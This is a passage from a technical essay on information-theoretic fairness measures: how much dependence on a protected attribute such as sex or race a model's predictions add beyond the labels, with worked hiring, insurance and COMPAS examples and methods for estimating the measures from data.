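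On average, both the cost and the prediction rise by 0.5 for each unit of age. A comparison of means would therefore find that the model has added nothing. But luck blurs the relationship between cost and age, and the prediction contains no luck. The correlation with age is 0.354 for the cost and 0.5 for the prediction, so the formula for normal variables gives

- LEG = −½ log₂(1 − 0.125) = 0.096 bits
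- IND = −½ log₂(1 − 0.25) = 0.208 bits

and IMI is 0.111 bits. SUF is zero, because age affects the cost only through X.

The same predictions can have a different IMI if the labels contain a different amount of luck. If the insurer averaged each driver's costs over four years, the variance of the luck would fall to 0.25 and IMI to 0.047 bits. If the variance were 4, IMI would be 0.171 bits. An insurer could therefore lower its IMI by collecting better labels, without changing any prices.

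### What a cut-off adds

Many organisations turn scores into decisions with a single cut-off. This cannot raise IND, by the data-processing inequality, but it can greatly raise ITV. In the hiring example by Plecko and Bareinboim, women score 0.49 and men score 0.51, so a cut-off at 0.5 widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100. IMI is about 1 bit before and after the cut-off, because the scores already reveal an applicant's sex.

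Plecko and Bareinboim define the margin complement M as a person's decision, coded 0 or 1, minus their score. With a cut-off of 0.5, a man with a score of 0.51 has a margin complement of 0.49, and a woman with a score of 0.49 has one of −0.49. Since the decision is the score plus M, the gap in decisions between groups is the gap in mean scores plus the gap in mean M. If the score is the best one under squared error and takes the attribute as an input, the gap in mean scores equals the gap in the labels. The gap in mean M is then the amount the cut-off adds to, or removes from, the gap the decisions inherit from the labels.

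They then split both parts by causal pathway. A direct effect goes directly from the attribute to the outcome, an indirect effect goes through variables that the attribute influences, and a spurious effect comes from background variables that are related to the attribute but not caused by it. The split requires a causal graph and assumes that the graph leaves out no confounding variables.

Their extended hiring example shows how it works. Suppose women's qualifications range uniformly from 0 to 1, and men's from 0.1 to 1.1. The probability of being hired is 0.1 plus half the qualification, plus another 0.05 for men. The best score equals this probability, and the company accepts everyone whose score is at least 0.5. (Plecko and Bareinboim describe the qualification as having or not having a PhD, but their results are correct only if it is continuous. The numbers here are illustrative.)

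| | Men | Women | ITV | IMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired in the past | 45% | 35% | – | – |
| Mean score | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.192 |
| Accepted by the cut-off | 40% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.027 |

Half of the original 10-point gap is direct, and half is an indirect effect of men's higher qualifications. The cut-off doubles both parts, to 10 points each in the decisions, but it lowers IMI. The scores identify the sex of a fifth of applicants with certainty, because only women score below 0.2 and only men score above 0.6, and most of this information is lost in the decisions.

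Plecko and Bareinboim also applied the method to real data:

- In intensive-care records, they examined a rule that would keep the half of patients at highest risk in the most acute unit. The direct effect of race made African-American patients less likely to stay there, and the cut-off added to this effect. Indirect and spurious effects worked in the other direction.
- For COMPAS, race had no statistically significant direct effect on reoffending but did have one on the company's score. A cut-off at 50 per cent made a pronounced contribution along every pathway.
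- In census data on US government employees, they examined a rule that would pay a starting bonus to people likely to earn more than $50,000. The direct effect favoured men, and the cut-off again added to it.

American discrimination law sometimes allows a practice that produces a disparity if the practice serves a business need. Plecko and Bareinboim propose that regulators who accept a pathway on these grounds should also say whether a cut-off may change the gap along it. Weak business necessity, as they define it, forbids such a change, and strong business necessity permits it.

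A cut-off can also make IMI negative, even if the original score was calibrated within each group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, explain that any further processing of a score preserves independence and separation, but a single cut-off generally does not preserve sufficiency, even when the scores equal the true probabilities. The people above the cut-off may have an average score of 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in another, so accepted people in the two groups have different probabilities of a positive label. SUF is then positive and can exceed SEP.

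Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that restores sufficiency by using a different rule for each group and deciding some cases at random. Decisions made this way must have an IMI of zero or more, so they reveal at least as much about the group as the labels do.

COMPAS comes close to satisfying sufficiency with only two risk categories, because the reoffending rates within each category were about the same for black and white defendants. According to the figures that Chiappa and Isaac reproduce, 52 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, a gap of 13 points. COMPAS classed 58 per cent of black defendants and 33 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk, a gap of 25 points. If the groups were equal in size, the labels would carry 0.012 bits of information about race and the risk categories 0.046 bits, an IMI of 0.034.

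### Comparing labels and predictions in the same form

A label usually records one outcome, such as a pass or a fail, whereas a score is a probability. Subtracting the information in one from the information in the other mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the format. The music model that has sex as an input shows how much the format matters:

| Output | ITV | IMI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 | 1 |
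| Score rounded down to tenths | 0.0075 | 0.50 |
| Decision with a cut-off at 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0018 |
| Outcome drawn at random with the scored probability | 0 | 0 |

Rounding down merges 0.907 with 0.903 but keeps 0.050 apart from 0.136, so the rounded scores still reveal the sex of everyone who failed the first test. Rounding to the nearest tenth, with halves going up, would also merge 0.050 with 0.136 and reduce IMI to 0.0018 bits. Such a small change in formatting should not decide whether a model counts as adding dependence.

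The IMI of a raw score measures how much more someone learns about the attribute from the score than from the outcome. This matters if the score reaches people who should not know the attribute. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes how researchers inferred patients' genetic markers from background facts about the patients and a model's recommended dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. Many later attacks use detailed outputs such as confidence values, although some use only the final label. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that such inference is most feasible when predictions are individual, stable and precise, and are stored with identifiers that link them to other records. IMI covers only part of this risk because it measures what the score reveals by itself, without background facts like those used in the warfarin attack.

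For yes-or-no decisions, the natural comparison is with yes-or-no labels. This comparison measures how much the model and the cut-off together add to the dependence that people experience. BiasAmp, the measure that Wang and colleagues used for automated scoring, makes this kind of comparison.

Drawing outcomes at random from the scores gives predictions the same form as labels without the need for a cut-off. The share of positive draws in each group equals the group's mean score. If that mean matches the group's mean label, as it does whenever the score is calibrated within each group, the draws depend on the attribute exactly as much as the labels do, and IMI is zero. For a binary label, this version of IMI therefore detects only errors in the groups' average scores. Continuous predictions need a draw from the whole predicted distribution. In the insurance example, adding a new random draw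 of luck, with a variance of 1, to each prediction lowers IND to 0.096 bits, the same as LEG.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) builds a general test of predictors on the same idea. In its example, a medical board receives patients' files with either the real five-year outcomes or outcomes drawn from a model's predicted probabilities. The model passes if the board cannot tell which it has received using any test from a chosen family. When the board does not see the predictions, this is closely equivalent to requiring the average prediction to be accurate in each of many subgroups. If the subgroups include the groups defined by A, passing the test keeps the IMI of the drawn outcomes close to zero.

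Random draws can also serve as actual decisions. Ashurst and colleagues point out that accepting each person with the scored probability keeps ITV at zero, where a cut-off might not. But random draws are less accurate. In the music example, they predict the final result correctly for 83 per cent of people, compared with 90.5 per cent for the cut-off. They may also give two people with identical records different decisions.

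Sampling has a further advantage when a model's outputs become training data for later models. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine photographs of female health workers that show twice as many nurses as doctors, with no visible difference between the two. A model that always chooses the more likely label labels every woman a nurse, while one that samples labels two thirds of them nurses, as in the original data. If users post these labels online and developers train the next model on them, the first model's error enters the new data, but the second model's labels preserve the original proportions. In experiments with language models, Taori and Hashimoto found that toxicity and repetition grew over rounds of retraining, but that sampling was substantially more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

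In principle, one could instead convert the labels into probabilities and compare those with the scores. The music model with sex as an input would then have an IMI of zero, because its scores are the true probabilities given its inputs. With real data, a developer would have to estimate these probabilities with another model, whose errors would affect the comparison. Outcomes also don't reveal what each person's probability was before the event. Dwork and colleagues observe that outcomes alone cannot even show whether all the probabilities were 0 or 1.

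## What a value of zero can hide

A perfect predictor has an IMI of zero because its predictions match the labels. But IMI equals SEP − SUF, so it is zero whenever those two gaps are equal, however large they are. For some models with an IMI of zero, the predictions are distributed across groups very differently from the labels.

### Three models with an IMI of zero

Suppose half the men and half the women pass a hiring test, and a model is right about every man and wrong about every woman. In symbols, Y and A are independent fair coins, and Ŷ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The model still predicts a pass for half of each sex, so neither the predictions alone nor the labels alone carry information about sex, and LEG, IND and IMI are all zero. But anyone who sees both the label and the prediction knows the applicant's sex, because the two match for men and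 differ for women. SEP and SUF are therefore both 1 bit, the largest possible value.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with less extreme models. If a model labels 90 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women correctly, and its errors balance so that it still predicts a pass for half of each sex, SEP and SUF are both 0.047 bits and IMI is zero.

In the second example, A records sex and race, which are independent, and each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the applicants. All the men and none of the women pass the test, whatever their race. The model predicts a pass for every white applicant and no black applicant, whatever their sex. LEG and IND are both 1 bit, so IMI is zero, although the model has replaced a disparity by sex with a disparity by race.

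Calculating IMI separately for each attribute reveals the exchange, since IMI is −1 bit for sex and +1 bit for race. But separate calculations can miss dependence on a combination of attributes. A model that accepted only white men and black women would show no dependence on sex alone or race alone, so the combined attribute is still needed. An exchange can also occur within one attribute that has several values, for example if the labels distinguish the youngest applicants from everyone else and the predictions distinguish the oldest.

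The third example returns to the 100 applicants, of whom 30 of the 50 men and 20 of the 50 women pass. A model predicts a pass for 20 men, all of whom do pass, and for 30 women, including all 20 who pass. Its predictions are correct for 80 per cent of each sex, but it reverses the disparity by predicting a pass for 40 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women. Mutual information does not depend on which group has the higher pass rate, so LEG and IND are both 0.029 bits and IMI is zero. SEP and SUF are both 0.171 bits.

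A cruder model reverses the disparity by giving every applicant the wrong prediction. Its predictions are the labels with "pass" and "fail" exchanged, so SEP and SUF are zero as well. ITV is zero for both models because it compares absolute gaps. Disparity amplification, Yeom and Tschantz's criterion based on total variation distance, does not register the reversal for the same reason.

### Four kinds of information

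Equal values of SEP and SUF can arise in different ways, and partial information decomposition was designed to tell such cases apart. Williams and Beer introduced it in 2010 as a way of dividing up what two sources reveal about a target. Here the sources are the label and the prediction, and the target is the protected attribute. The information I(A;Y,Ŷ) has four parts:

- U_Ŷ, the unique information in the prediction, which the label lacks
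- U_Y, the unique information in the label, which the prediction lacks
- S, the shared information, available from either one
- J, the joint information (usually called synergy), available only to someone who has both

Hamman and Dutta applied this decomposition to the three fairness criteria. In the notation used here, their result, together with the corresponding equation for the legacy, is:

IND = U_Ŷ + S

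LEG = U_Y + S

SEP = U_Ŷ + J

SUF = U_Y + J

They do not discuss IMI, but it follows by subtraction. Taking LEG from IND cancels the shared part, and taking SUF from SEP cancels the joint part. Both give

IMI = U_Ŷ − U_Y

IMI is the unique information in the predictions minus the unique information in the labels. It is zero when the two are equal, and the shared and joint information do not affect it.

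Hamman and Dutta describe hiring models in which only one part is present. If the labels do not differ between groups but the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the predictions contain 1 bit of unique information. If the label matches the group nine times in ten and the model predicts every label correctly, the labels and predictions share 0.53 bits of information about the group. If the model guesses at random instead, the same 0.53 bits are unique to the labels. Their example of purely joint information is a variant of the exclusive-or model.

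The equations also show that removing unique information from the predictions lowers both IND and SEP, and removing joint information lowers both SEP and SUF. Shared information appears only in IND. Because the data fix the legacy, any shared information that a developer removes becomes unique information in the labels and raises SUF. In Hamman and Dutta's experiment on the Adult data, combined penalties turned the entire legacy into unique information in the labels.

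### How to define unique information

Mutual information alone does not determine the four parts, because it gives only three independent equations for four unknowns (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*). Defining one part determines the other three.

Hamman and Dutta use a definition from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*:

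U_Ŷ = min I_Q(Ŷ;A|Y)

The minimum is over every joint distribution Q of A, Y and Ŷ that has the same attribute-by-label and attribute-by-prediction tables as the real one. I_Q is the mutual information calculated from Q.

This is like reshuffling the predictions within each group, with the men's predictions dealt out again among the men and the women's among the women. Each group keeps its pass rate and its predicted pass rate, so LEG and IND stay the same, but different people now get the wrong predictions, so SEP changes. The lowest SEP that any reshuffling can reach is the unique information in the predictions. The part of SEP that reshuffling can remove is the joint information, which depends on how labels and predictions were matched within the groups.

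IMI equals IND − LEG, which the reshuffling cannot change. IMI also equals SEP − SUF, so SEP and SUF rise and fall together. The arrangement with the lowest SEP therefore also has the lowest SUF, which is the unique information in the labels.

Bertschinger and colleagues justify the definition by considering what unique information could be used for. If the predictions contain information about sex that the labels lack, there should be some decision, with a reward that depends on the applicant's sex, that can be made better using the predictions than using the labels. How useful the predictions or the labels are for such a decision depends only on how each relates to sex, so they conclude that unique information should depend only on the two tables.

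They then prove when it is zero. U_Ŷ is zero exactly when there are probabilities λ(ŷ|y) such that

P(a,ŷ) = Σ_y P(a,y) λ(ŷ|y)

for every group a and prediction ŷ. In other words, someone who had only the labels could degrade them, by adding random errors at the same rates for everyone, and produce stand-in predictions that depend on the attribute exactly as the real ones do. By a theorem of Blackwell's, this is possible exactly when the labels are at least as good a guide as the predictions for every decision about the attribute.

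This condition is weaker than separation. Separation requires the model's actual predictions to be a degraded copy of the labels, person by person, whereas this condition only requires that some degraded copy of the labels could match the model's prediction rates in each group. The equal-rates model from the earlier hiring example predicts a pass for half of each sex. A coin toss would give the same rates, so U_Ŷ is zero, and the model's SEP of 0.079 bits is entirely joint information.

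Unique information in the predictions can also be positive when IMI is negative. For example, the cautious model from the discussion of normalisation predicts a pass for only 15 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women, when 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women actually pass. Its IMI is −0.008 bits, but 75 per cent of the people it predicts will pass are men, compared with 60 per cent of those who actually pass.

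A bet that costs £7 and pays £10 if the applicant is a man is worth taking when we know the applicant has a predicted pass, but not when we know only that they passed the test. If the bet cost £5.50, the labels would be the better guide, because they would make it worth taking on many more applicants, though with a smaller profit on each. Each source is therefore better for some decisions. The minimisation gives 0.009 bits of unique information in the predictions and 0.017 in the labels, and IMI is only the difference between them.

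### The three examples decomposed

The table gives the values in bits under this definition, with a perfect predictor for the 100 applicants added for comparison.

| Model | IMI | SEP | SUF | U_Ŷ | U_Y | S | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about men, wrong about women | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sex replaced by race | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disparity reversed, 80 per cent right | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.171 |
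| Disparity reversed, always wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Perfect predictor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0 |

In the exclusive-or model, reshuffling the women's predictions can make all of them correct. SEP then falls to zero, so there is no unique information on either side.

Unique information does expose the exchange of sex for race. Each group there has a single label and a single prediction, so reshuffling changes nothing and SEP stays at 1 bit. (The table of examples in the 2013 version of the paper by Bertschinger and colleagues gives this case 1 bit of joint information. Their own proposition on it gives zero, and the total of 2 bits leaves no room for more.)

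Neither reversed model has any unique information, because anyone who has the labels can swap "pass" and "fail" to produce predictions with the same group rates. Every number in the table is the same for the always-wrong model and the perfect predictor.

### Why IMI needs SEP and SUF beside it

Reshuffling predictions within groups doesn't change IMI or, under this definition, the unique and shared parts, so none of these figures depends on who receives the wrong predictions. SEP and SUF do depend on this, because both include the joint part. A report that gave IMI and the unique information without SEP or SUF would make the exclusive-or model look harmless.

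SEP and SUF also capture all the unique information, because none of the parts is negative, so U_Ŷ can't exceed SEP and U_Y can't exceed SUF. If SEP and SUF are both below 0.005 bits, then so are both kinds of unique information and the joint information, which rules out anything like the first two examples without carrying out the minimisation. The minimisation is useful when SEP and SUF are both large and a developer wants to know why. In the exclusive-or model, the problem is the errors the model makes about women, while in the second example the predictions reveal a characteristic that the labels do not.

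When outcomes are yes-or-no, a reader who sees an IMI of zero still needs to know how large SEP and SUF are. If groups have different pass rates, SEP and SUF can both be zero only when the predictions are all right or all wrong, as the results on binary outcomes showed. So if a model with an IMI of zero gets some predictions right and others wrong, its SEP and SUF are equal and positive. A model with 0.001 bits of each is very different from one with 0.171 bits of each.

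None of these quantities shows the direction of a disparity. Swapping "pass" and "fail" in all of a model's predictions leaves IND, SEP and SUF unchanged. A low accuracy score would reveal a model that is always wrong, but not one that is right for 80 per cent of each sex. Comparing each group's predicted and actual pass rates shows whether a model has reversed a disparity, so the report should include both.

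### Incompatible definitions

The minimisation is only one of many ways to define the parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare 19 measures and find no consensus on which is best. The exchange of sex for race is close to the example that started the dispute, in which the target is simply a copy of two independent coins. Three well-known definitions divide its 2 bits as follows:

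| Definition | U_Ŷ | U_Y | S | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimisation (Bertschinger and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Williams and Beer's original measure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

For each value of the target, Williams and Beer's measure counts the smaller of the two sources' contributions as shared. The label and the prediction each supply 1 bit about each of the four groups, so the measure counts 1 bit as shared, even though one source concerns only sex and the other only race. Critics object that it treats equal amounts of information as the same information. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) summarises their complaint that the measure overestimates shared and joint information and underestimates unique information.

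The shared-exclusions measure quantifies what two observers both know when one sees the label and the other sees the prediction. If both see a pass, each knows that the label or the prediction is a pass. This rules out the one group of the four in which neither is a pass, and raises the probability of the true group from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.415 bits. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) regard this as a legitimate idea of sharing and argue against requiring every measure to give zero here.

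The same measure can give negative values. In the exclusive-or model, suppose again that both observers see a pass. What they both know leaves three equally likely combinations, and label and prediction match in only one of them. The applicant is in fact a man, but the probability of this falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The shared information is therefore −0.585 bits, so each source must have 0.585 bits of unique information for its total to be zero.

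So unique information exposes the second example and misses the first only under some definitions. Williams and Beer's measure misses both, and the shared-exclusions measure detects both. According to Liardi and colleagues, only 5 of the 19 measures assign a source zero unique information exactly when a degraded version of the other source could replace it. They also report objections to the minimisation, including that it can exaggerate shared information by creating correlations between the sources that the real data lack.

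IMI, SEP and SUF are calculated directly from the probabilities, so they do not depend on the choice of definition. The equation IMI = U_Ŷ − U_Y also holds under any definition whose parts add up as the four equations require. Kolchinsky has proposed dropping that requirement. Matthias and colleagues reply that the parts would then no longer fit their names, because any information one source provides must be either available from the other source or not.

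Hamman and Dutta state that their main results hold for any definition, but their proofs assume that no part is negative. With two sources, 10 of the 19 measures satisfy this assumption. Their inequalities between IND, SEP and SUF hold even if a part is negative, because they follow from the identity alone.

If the parts must also be non-negative, the unique information in the predictions is at least IMI and at most the smaller of IND and SEP. If any one of IND, LEG, SEP and SUF is zero, two of the parts must be zero and the equations fix the other two. All non-negative definitions therefore give the same parts for the exclusive-or model, where LEG is zero, and for any model that satisfies independence, separation or sufficiency exactly. For the equal-reliability model, which satisfies sufficiency, they all give 0.0955 bits of unique information in the predictions, 0.029 bits of shared information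 and zero for the other two parts.

All 19 measures are unaffected by relabelling, so each gives an always-wrong model the same decomposition as a perfect predictor. Switching to another definition would not distinguish the two models.

With several protected attributes, IMI can be calculated one attribute at a time. Its value for sex and race together is its value for sex plus its value for race among people of the same sex. In the second example, this is −1 + 1 = 0. Matthias and colleagues prove that the parts cannot all follow such a rule if they are non-negative and do not depend on the order of the attributes.

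The proof uses a small example in which the label and prediction are independent fair coin flips, the label determines sex, and race depends on whether the label and prediction match. Starting with sex, the label and prediction share no information, because the prediction reveals nothing about sex. Once sex is known, the label adds nothing about race, so the total shared information is zero. Starting with race, neither the label nor the prediction reveals anything alone, but once race is known, each determines sex, so the total is 1 bit. Because the total depends on the order, an analyst who wants unique information about sex and race together must calculate it for the combined attribute.

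The other limit applies to comparing the labels with the predictions of two models at once, which involves three sources. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that the minimisation-based decomposition cannot be extended to three sources within Williams and Beer's framework without negative parts. IMI, SEP and SUF avoid this problem because each model can be compared with the labels separately.

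## Estimating the measure from data

The examples so far have used exact probabilities, but an auditor has to estimate LEG and IND from a sample of people whose group, label and prediction are known. The sample should leave out anyone the model trained on. A model that has memorised its training labels reproduces them for those people, so its estimated IMI on them would be zero even if the model adds dependence for other people.

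### Counting categories

When the group, label and prediction are all categorical, the simplest method is to count the people in each combination of group and label, and of group and prediction, then put the shares into the formulas as if they were probabilities. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. If the 100 applicants in the hiring example are a random sample from a larger pool, the earlier values for the equal-reliability model (a LEG of 0.029 bits and an IND of 0.1245) are plug-in estimates.

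The difference between the two terms can also be written as a single average over people:

IMI = average of log₂( P(a|ŷ) / P(a|y) )

For each person, P(a|ŷ) is their group's share of the people with the same prediction, and P(a|y) is their group's share of the people with the same label. A person contributes a positive amount to the estimate if their group is easier to guess from the prediction than from the label.

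An auditor should estimate both terms using data on the same people. A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so an auditor might calculate IND for all applicants and LEG only for the accepted ones. The result would mix the effect of the model with the difference between the two populations, and it would no longer equal SEP − SUF.

### Why the estimates come out too high

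Suppose men and women have the same pass rate in the population. In a sample of 1,000, their pass rates will still differ slightly, and a difference in either direction makes the plug-in estimate of mutual information positive. The estimate is therefore too high on average.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of this error from an older result about entropy. The plug-in entropy of a variable with r categories is too low by about (r − 1)/(2N) nats, where N is the number of people. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z). If X has r categories and Z has s, the pair has rs, and the three errors combine to

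−(r − 1)/(2N) − (s − 1)/(2N) + (rs − 1)/(2N) = (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N)

To a first approximation, this error does not depend on how strong the true dependence is. For SEP and SUF, the same formula applies within each label or each prediction, and the results add up. With two groups, yes-or-no labels, scores sorted into ten bins and 1,000 people, the errors are:

| | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| LEG | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
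| IND | 0.0045 | 0.0065 |
| SEP | 0.0090 | 0.0130 |
| SUF | 0.0050 | 0.0072 |
| IMI | 0.0040 | 0.0058 |

A model that added no dependence would therefore appear to add about 0.006 bits, three times the true IMI of the music model without sex as an input (0.0018 bits).

If K_A, K_Y and K_Ŷ are the numbers of groups, labels and predictions, and N is the sample size, the average error in estimated IMI is about (K_A − 1)(K_Ŷ − K_Y)/(2N) nats. This error is approximately zero when labels and predictions have the same number of categories, which is another reason to compare yes-or-no decisions with yes-or-no labels. Even then, the estimates of SEP and SUF are too high on average. In a sample of 100 applicants, a yes-or-no model that satisfied separation perfectly would have an estimated SEP of about 0.014 bits on average.

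### Correcting the bias

The obvious remedy is to subtract the error the formula predicts. The correction is the same for every sample of a given size, so, as Bâ points out, it does not make the estimate more variable. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) uses such a correction to compare dependence between variables that have different numbers of categories. IMI requires the same comparison whenever the predictions have more categories than the labels.

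The formula counts every combination of categories as possible. With a perfect predictor, some combinations never occur, because it never gives a passing applicant a fail. The plug-in SEP of a perfect predictor is exactly zero, so subtracting the full correction would make it negative.

Sparse tables cause larger errors. Suppose each of 1,000 people, half of them women, has a unique score. Within the sample, the score then identifies the person and therefore their sex, so the plug-in IND is 1 bit even if the scores are random numbers. The formula subtracts 0.72 bits, leaving 0.28 bits of spurious dependence.

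*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows the opposite failure on real networks. Where the cells of the table were well filled, the average correction was 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. Where they were sparse, it averaged 3.739 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.169 bits, even though mutual information cannot be negative. The paper also tries three more elaborate corrections and finds that these "fail silently" on sparse tables, which is arguably worse, since an analyst can at least recognize a negative estimate as an error.

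Negative values have led some people to avoid subtraction. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, use mutual information to decide which properties of users' requests are related. They multiply each estimate by a factor that is near 1 when the sample is large compared with the table and near 0 when it is small. That suits their purpose, but it would distort IMI. With 1,000 people, the factor is 0.98 for a table of two groups by two labels and 0.91 for two groups by ten score bins. If the estimates of LEG and IND were both 0.278 bits, the factors would change the IMI from zero to −0.020 bits. Raising negative estimates of LEG or IND to zero before subtracting one from the other can cause a similar distortion, so they are better left negative.

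Permutation can correct the bias without a formula. The auditor shuffles group memberships among the people, keeping each person's label and prediction together, and recalculates LEG, IND and the difference. Shuffling removes any real dependence on the group, so whatever remains is sampling error. The auditor averages each quantity over several hundred shuffles to estimate its bias, then subtracts that average from the original estimate. For SEP, the auditor shuffles only among people with the same label, and for SUF only among people with the same prediction.

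This correction adapts to the actual table, including rare categories, but it doesn't work when every score is different. Every shuffle would then also give an IND of 1 bit, so the corrected IND would be zero even if everyone's sex could be determined from the scores. Such scores have to be grouped into wider bins or handled with one of the methods for continuous data.

The shuffles should also not be used to test whether IMI is zero, because they show what happens when the group is unrelated to both the labels and the predictions. A model can have an IMI of zero even when both depend strongly on the group.

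### Intervals that move both terms together

A bootstrap shows how much an estimate would vary between samples. The auditor draws N people at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculates LEG, IND and their difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. Each draw must keep a person's group, label and prediction together so that an unusual draw affects both LEG and IND.

In large samples, the standard error of IMI is the standard deviation of log₂( P(a|ŷ) / P(a|y) ) across people, divided by √N. For the equal-reliability model and 100 applicants, this gives 0.051 bits. The standard errors of LEG and IND are 0.029 and 0.057 bits, so treating them as if they came from separate samples would give 0.064 bits and make the interval too wide.

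The estimated IMI of that model is 0.0955 bits, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.195. So 100 applicants are not quite enough to show that a model adds dependence, even when it doubles the gap in pass rates. With 1,000 applicants in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.064 to 0.127.

Bootstrapping adds the upward bias a second time, because a resample contains repeated people, which makes the variables look more closely related. In the example with ten score bins, the original IMI is about 0.006 bits too high and the resampled values are on average about 0.012 bits too high. An interval taken directly from the resampled values would therefore be centred too high. If E is the original estimate and the middle 95 per cent of resampled values run from L to U, an interval from 2E − U to 2E − L removes the bias to a first approximation.

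Both kinds of interval can fail when the label and the prediction are equally good evidence about everyone's group, because the logarithm is then zero for every person and so is the formula's standard error. Zero is right for a perfect predictor. But the standard error is also zero when neither the labels nor the predictions depend on the group, even though there is still sampling error, which does not follow a normal distribution. Bâ connects this case with Wilks' theorem, under which 2N times an estimate of mutual information in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. This gives a test for LEG or IND alone. For the 100 applicants, 2N times LEG is 4.03, just above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84, so even the 20-point gap in their results is barely distinguishable from chance.

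All of these intervals describe one fixed model. Wang and Russakovsky observe that training with a new random seed tends to change a model's accuracy very little but its fairness measures more, and recommend intervals across training runs. An organisation that retrains its model every month needs intervals of this kind too, because its next model may have a different IMI from the one it audited.

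### Nearest neighbours

For two continuous variables, such as age and a predicted cost, the usual alternative to bins is the estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, or KSG. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes it as binning with a bin size that adapts to the data. It has three steps:

1. For each person, find the distance to the k-th nearest other person, where k is a small number such as 3. The distance between two people is the larger of their differences in age and in prediction.
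2. Count the people within that distance in age alone, n_A, and in prediction alone, n_Ŷ.
3. Put the counts into the formula for mutual information in nats, which *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) gives as

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_Ŷ + 1) ]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With 1,000 people and no relationship between age and prediction, a square just large enough to hold three neighbours typically spans about 55 people on each axis. If age determines the prediction, people who are close in age are also close in prediction, so the counts fall to about three and the estimate rises. When the auditor uses the same k and N for labels and predictions, the first two terms cancel and IMI depends only on the counts.

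The counts cannot fall much below k, so the KSG estimate has a ceiling, which is about 8.6 bits for 1,000 people and k = 3. The insurer's price that rises by exactly a penny for each year of age carries infinite information about age, but its estimate would be finite and would grow with the sample size. A finite estimate is therefore no evidence that the true value is finite.

Distances also depend on units. Measuring prices in pence instead of pounds can change who counts as a neighbour, and therefore the estimate, even though the true mutual information stays the same. Converting both variables to ranks first avoids this. Repeated values also cause difficulty, because drivers who cost nothing are all at distance zero from one another in cost. The mixed estimators mentioned earlier, which are designed for partly discrete variables, handle these ties.

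A bootstrap is especially unsuitable for nearest-neighbour estimators, because a person drawn twice becomes their own nearest neighbour. *When Does Text Inform?* instead uses a method by Holmes and Nemenman, which relies on the variance of the estimate falling in proportion to 1/N. For IMI, an auditor could split the sample into ten parts, calculate the difference in each, and divide the variance of the ten results by ten to estimate the variance for the full sample.

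### Classifiers that guess the attribute

A categorical attribute allows a different approach, which Steinberg and colleagues developed so that an auditor need not estimate the densities of scores. The auditor trains a classifier to predict each person's group from the score. If it reports a probability ρ(a|ŷ) for each group, then

IND ≈ average of log₂( ρ(a|ŷ) / share of group a )

where each person contributes the probability that the classifier gave to their actual group. The ratio is large when the score makes the group much easier to guess than the group's share alone does. A second classifier that uses the label estimates LEG in the same way. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the groups' shares:

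IMI ≈ average of log₂( ρ(a|ŷ) / ρ(a|y) )

SEP and SUF need a third classifier that uses both the label and the score. Its probabilities cancel in SEP − SUF, so the identity holds exactly for the estimates, however badly this classifier performs, as long as every term is computed on the same people.

Steinberg and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated people, calculating each person's probabilities with classifiers trained only on other people. In one test, the label depended on the group and the score did not, so the true IND was zero. They do not report LEG, but their normalised results imply a value of about 0.31 bits. The estimates were about −0.013 bits for IND and −0.32 bits for IMI.

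The small negative value for IND shows how the method errs. On new people, an imperfect classifier gives lower log-probabilities on average than the true ones. The estimate of IND is therefore too low on average, by the divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. The estimate of LEG is also too low on average, and the size of either error is unknown. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier guesses poorly, it is hard to tell whether the score is fair or the classifier is inadequate.

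### Neural estimators and lower bounds

Neural estimators can handle inputs that are too complex for either method, such as images or text. The network receives real pairs, such as a person's age with that person's prediction, and false pairs made by shuffling, and learns a function T that scores real pairs highly. The estimator known as MINE uses the inequality

I(X;Z) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln( average of e^T over false pairs )

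The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant. Training raises the right-hand side towards the true value. Estimation error can make the result exceed that value, so even the bound is reliable only when the auditor calculates it on enough new data.

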